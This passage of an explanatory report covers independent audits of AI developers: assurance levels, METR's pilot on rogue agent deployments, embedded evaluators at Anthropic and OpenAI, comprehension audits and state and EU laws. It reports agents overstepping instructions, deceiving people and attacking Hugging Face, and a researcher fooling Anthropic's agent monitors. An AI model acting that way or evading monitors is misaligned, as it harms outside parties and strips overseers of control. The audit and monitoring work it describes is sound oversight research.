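| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about every model, plus internal messages about safety. The auditor can examine any decision. | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs. | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties. |
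| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, the hardware, and the premises at short notice. Several independent teams take part. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. | Entirely new methods of evasion. |

An AAL-1 audit relies mainly on surrogate measures. The auditors run their own tests for abilities such as writing cyberattacks, and otherwise rely largely on what the company tells them. Process evidence becomes important at AAL-2, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, read its release checklists and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They can then report that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, whereas an AAL-1 auditor could report only that the company has one.

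Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

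Auditors at every level should treat the whole company as their subject, the paper argues, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company. It describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, tool or instruction after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination.
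- The public product is secure, but thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected training system.

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which left its human-feedback platforms uncovered, is an example of the first problem.

Audit findings also go out of date, some faster than others. A company's safety culture changes slowly enough for an annual review, but a new model or a serious incident needs its own review, and the settings of a live product need continuous automated checks. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that readers know when to stop relying on them. They also want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

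The table's last two columns record the judgment of experts, many of whom work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Planting faults for audit teams to find would test that judgment. If AAL-2 teams found no more of them than AAL-1 teams, the extra months and money would be hard to justify.

### A smaller design for deployed tools

A housing agency that buys one AI tool is unlikely to spend $300,000 on auditing it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a lighter procedure that covers both the work behind the tool and the results. It has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the tool's life, interview questions for each of those people, a grid for rating the tool against good practice, and a report template that borrows from accounting.

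The researchers tried the procedure on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. They also interviewed experts about the design. They concluded, on what they described as early evidence, that the procedure was usable in both organizations and could identify problems specific to each tool.

This work is at a very early stage. Two trials can show that people can carry out the procedure and that it finds problems, but not how many problems it misses. Good ratings on the grid may also have little to do with whether the agency houses the people who most need housing. The agency could begin to find out by having two teams rate the same tool separately, then comparing their ratings with a year of allocation decisions.

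### METR's pilot at four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally, to find out whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. An audit tied to a product release could miss this risk, since the agents may run on models the companies never release.

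The procedure was the same for each company:

1. The company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning.
2. It supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how its staff used and monitored agents, and how fast its research was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for the company.
4. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
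5. METR wrote a public report on all four companies, which none of them had the right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication.

METR organized the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. For means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). For motive, it collected incidents in which agents had overstepped their instructions or deceived people, some of which the companies had reported privately. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehavior. For opportunity, it studied the companies' monitoring. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the company's monitors, in a separate project that contributed to the report.

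That researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes, and they can read the AI equivalent, an agent's written reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

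The design combines kinds of evidence that many audits keep separate. The incidents are outcomes, the benchmarks are surrogates, and the information about monitoring concerns process. An auditor with only the benchmarks would know what the agents could do, but little about whether anyone would notice them doing it. The audit still relied on the companies' word alone for some important facts, such as that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look readable.

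METR acknowledges the pilot's limits. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without anyone knowing. Companies could remove or anonymize non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a removal, partly to stay on good terms with the companies. For the same reason, it avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

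The right to leave silently is the most serious of these limits because it can bias the whole report. Suppose six companies join, three have badly flawed monitoring, and two of those three withdraw after seeing their private reports. The public would read about four companies, only one with a serious problem. METR named its four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew. Anthropic had given up this option for METR's review of its February risk report by letting METR announce the review in advance.

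METR's greater freedom in the pilot did not carry over to its next project with OpenAI. In June 2026, a month after the pilot report came out, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Readers knew that the terms differed only because METR disclosed it.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

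In a September 12 essay calling for slower progress in AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company. They have company laptops, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

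Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last exception to Anthropic's worry about leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators are also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. In return, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

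Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal is unjustified. These terms came out of hard bargaining. Days earlier, according to NDTV, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

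Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier's terms. Readers of an externally reviewed report therefore need to know which tier the reviewer was in.

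Anthropic compares the arrangement to placing bank examiners inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiner and cannot remove one, whereas Anthropic chose METR and the arrangement does not legally require it to keep METR there.

### What METR published in November

The first detailed result of such deep access came from a different project. On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work had begun well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from theirs.

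METR analyzed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI assistance was much of the reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that progress on benchmarks over the past year appeared to match that of the previous two years combined. METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

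Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of material that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

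McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other companies how to achieve it and so increase the danger that worries METR. The argument has some force, because the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. It also suits the commercial interests of a company that was about to sell shares to the public. A second auditor with the same access could test METR's interpretation without publishing anything secret. Brundage and colleagues ask for something similar at AAL-3, where an oversight body would receive the complete report and could inspect the audit itself.

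Companies also have some reason to worry about whether an auditor can keep their secrets safe. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### OpenAI's four agreements

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site, and that further invitations brought the total to six. There was too much material for three people to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often left out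 key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand.

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

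| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One training run, within which METR sets the priorities. A broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement. |
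| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. |
| Goodfire | Signals inside the models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's task resembles reviewing a small safety case. It will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The first claim is about process, while the third is about outcomes and requires a search of real records. If Apollo finds no attempts, the strength of that finding will depend on the fourth claim, since undetectable attempts would produce the same result.

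OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This process is cumbersome, but a formal confirmation puts the company on record, which an informal interview does not.

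Critics object mostly to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. It has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, so an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would probably go elsewhere.

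OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standard form yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes protection against blind spots as a benefit of outside assessment. Von Arx argues that it is employees who tell assessors where the blind spots are.

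Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would give the company less control over what is investigated and who investigates it. thezvi calls the partners credible and the projects valuable, but agrees that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, says that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He says that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given the promise, nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed him and two others, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

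The largest gap is that none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is central to an AAL-2 audit. Even if Apollo, METR and Transluce each do excellent work on training, testing and monitoring, the public would still not know whether managers had released a model against the company's own rules.

The four assessments have just begun. METR's most recent published work on OpenAI's safeguards comes from an earlier project. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In October, METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

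### Money and goodwill

In most industries, the company under audit pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to offend it. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models, which it also uses for its own research, as Scripps News notes. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Few other auditors could fund themselves this way, and an auditor with few donors may come to depend on them instead.

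Commercial auditors need other protections. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, earn revenue from several sources and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. Anthropic says that its embedded evaluators must neither own a stake in it nor depend on it financially. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi writes that the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down, which suggests some independence of mind.

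An auditor that works for free is still not independent if the company can end its access. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an unpaid auditor may still rely on a developer for data and models, and that there are very few leading developers. An auditor that loses access to one of them loses access to a large part of the field. METR's restraint over removals and unflattering claims in its pilot shows that this pressure affects even an organization that takes no fees.

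Contracts can reduce the pressure on auditors. A developer could agree in advance to a fixed term that it cannot cut short because of a finding, a public notice when the audit starts, and publication by a set date. These terms would make it harder to remove a critical auditor mid-audit, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract. Only a rule requiring every developer to have an auditor chosen by someone else would remove that option.

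### Comprehension audits

The audits described so far examine models, documents and controls. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed examining the developers themselves to find out whether anyone still understands the work. Leading AI companies report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. A person can supervise and approve this work without understanding the result.

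Suppose a team has used AI agents to rebuild the filter that removes dangerous material from a model's training data. A comprehension audit of this work would go as follows.

**Selection.** The auditors already follow the company's projects. They choose the filter because it is important, because signs such as sparse code review make them suspicious, or at random. Each audit covers a "contribution", a piece of work with a purpose, however many code changes or agents went into it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

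During preparation, the auditors study the design, code, experiments and decision records without telling the team. They may use AI to learn the material, but must understand it well enough to lead the discussion themselves. If they drop a suspicious case at this stage, they write a short report explaining why.

The company proposes who will attend the meeting. The auditors check the names against the work history and can insist on someone who played a material part in the work. The meeting follows at short notice. If the company doesn't hold it in time, the auditors record "Unable to Assess", which puts the work on hold until the meeting happens.

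In an oral examination, the auditors question the team for up to about 90 minutes. They ask open questions, such as what a filter removes, why the team chose a particular threshold, or what happens to texts in other languages. They restate the answers to check that they have understood, and follow up. The team can use software to find and display its work but not to produce answers, and it must say if it learned something only after finishing the job.

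The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research decisions, and good familiarity with the results. It doesn't have to explain the trained model's behavior beyond what the field as a whole can explain. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as at least one person can answer each important question.

**Grading.** The auditors give one of three grades:

| Grade | When it applies | What follows |
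|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer adequately on every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The team did not understand a noncritical part | A deadline, a manager responsible for meeting it, and a follow-up check |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers about something important | The company halts any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem |

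After repeated failures, or a single failure that affects a critical system, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The consequences fall on projects and managers. The employees who answered the questions should not be penalized in their performance reviews, much as LOSA protects pilots.

**Appeal.** The team sees a draft and can request corrections. If it still disagrees, it can appeal to an audit review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study for a second examination, but it can order a new audit by different auditors. The halt continues during the appeal unless the team fixes the problem first.

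No company has yet tried this. Bodkin and colleagues call the lack of real-world experience a meaningful limitation and describe their grading criteria as immature. They suggest starting with a pilot at a leading developer in which a failing grade would not stop any work.

Some evidence supports the premises. In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learning a new programming library understood it less well if they used AI. A 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues found that people who feel accountable for a decision check automated advice more carefully. Neither finding establishes that a company whose staff pass oral examinations will produce safer AI. A team may fully understand its filter and still misjudge how a model trained on the filtered data will behave.

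Auditors could halt a release by wrongly failing a team that understands its work. Suppose every team understands its work, and auditors conduct 17 audits a quarter and wrongly fail 5% of teams. The chance of at least one unjustified halt in a quarter would be 58% (1 − 0.95¹⁷). The proposal includes regular calibration between auditors and allowances for nervousness, disability and limited fluency. It would be wise to measure the error rate in a pilot before the grades can stop a release, for example by having two teams of auditors grade the same recorded meeting.

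Some researchers would let AI systems check the work instead, since AI can read far more of it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has proved that AI review is adequate, so people need to understand the systems, including those that do the reviewing. Competition is perhaps the harder problem. A company that halts a release over a failed examination gives its rivals time to catch up, so companies have a reason to weaken the standard. The researchers think rules that bind all developers would be the best protection.

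Neither of the new embedding arrangements includes tests of staff's understanding. METR's team at Anthropic might have enough access to run them, since it sees internal systems and can talk to staff. Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI would not allow them, because auditors who can speak freely only with approved employees can't test a team without notice or insist that a particular engineer attend.

### What the laws ask auditors to judge

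The agreements with METR, Apollo and the others are voluntary. The White House agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted independent evaluations is also voluntary, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. State and European rules differ in how much they rely on auditors and in what auditors are meant to examine.

| Measure | Approach |
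|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audits, starting in 2028 |
| New York, RAISE Act (signed in December 2025) | Large developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The state relies on these disclosures more than on auditors. |
| California, SB 813 (as proposed in 2025) | Private bodies with state approval certify developers, which then have a better defense if someone sues them |
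| California, AB 1405 | A bill to register AI auditors. It defines an audit in terms of internal controls and processes. |
| European Union, code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers that sign it have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and report to the EU's AI Office |

The European code and AB 1405 take nearly opposite approaches. Under the code, outsiders mostly test what a model can do, which yields surrogate measures and could miss a company that ignores its own test results. AB 1405's definition would let an auditor examine a company's controls in detail without testing the model at all, so the audit could miss a dangerous model from a company with excellent paperwork.

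SB 813 would give certified developers an advantage in court, which could persuade companies to accept demanding audits without being ordered to. It could also lead them to look for the most lenient certifier, so much would depend on whether the state was willing to withdraw its approval from lax certifiers.

Annual audits like those in Illinois are better for checking things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, than for checking individual models. The first of these audits will begin in 2028, when the models METR examined in its 2026 pilot will probably be obsolete. A law could address this by also requiring the reviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend after major releases and serious incidents.

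TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objects that audits of this kind call for subjective judgments. The disagreement among doctors, psychiatrists and security assessors suggests that this objection has some merit. A law could limit automatic penalties to factual findings, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised. It could also require two auditors to judge independently whether those tests were adequate and to publish both opinions.

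Removing judgment entirely would make audits more consistent, but auditors could then approve a safety case like the Nimrod's. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, illustrates the problem. Bodkin and colleagues explain that audits under it check whether a company has the right management processes, but not whether the staff understand the systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. The gap in its biological-weapons filters opened four months later. The certificate was not meant to cover such a gap, but a customer who took it as evidence of safety would have been mistaken.

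Lawsuits can also produce evidence. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years, but a court, unlike OpenAI's embedded assessors, can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its employees testify.
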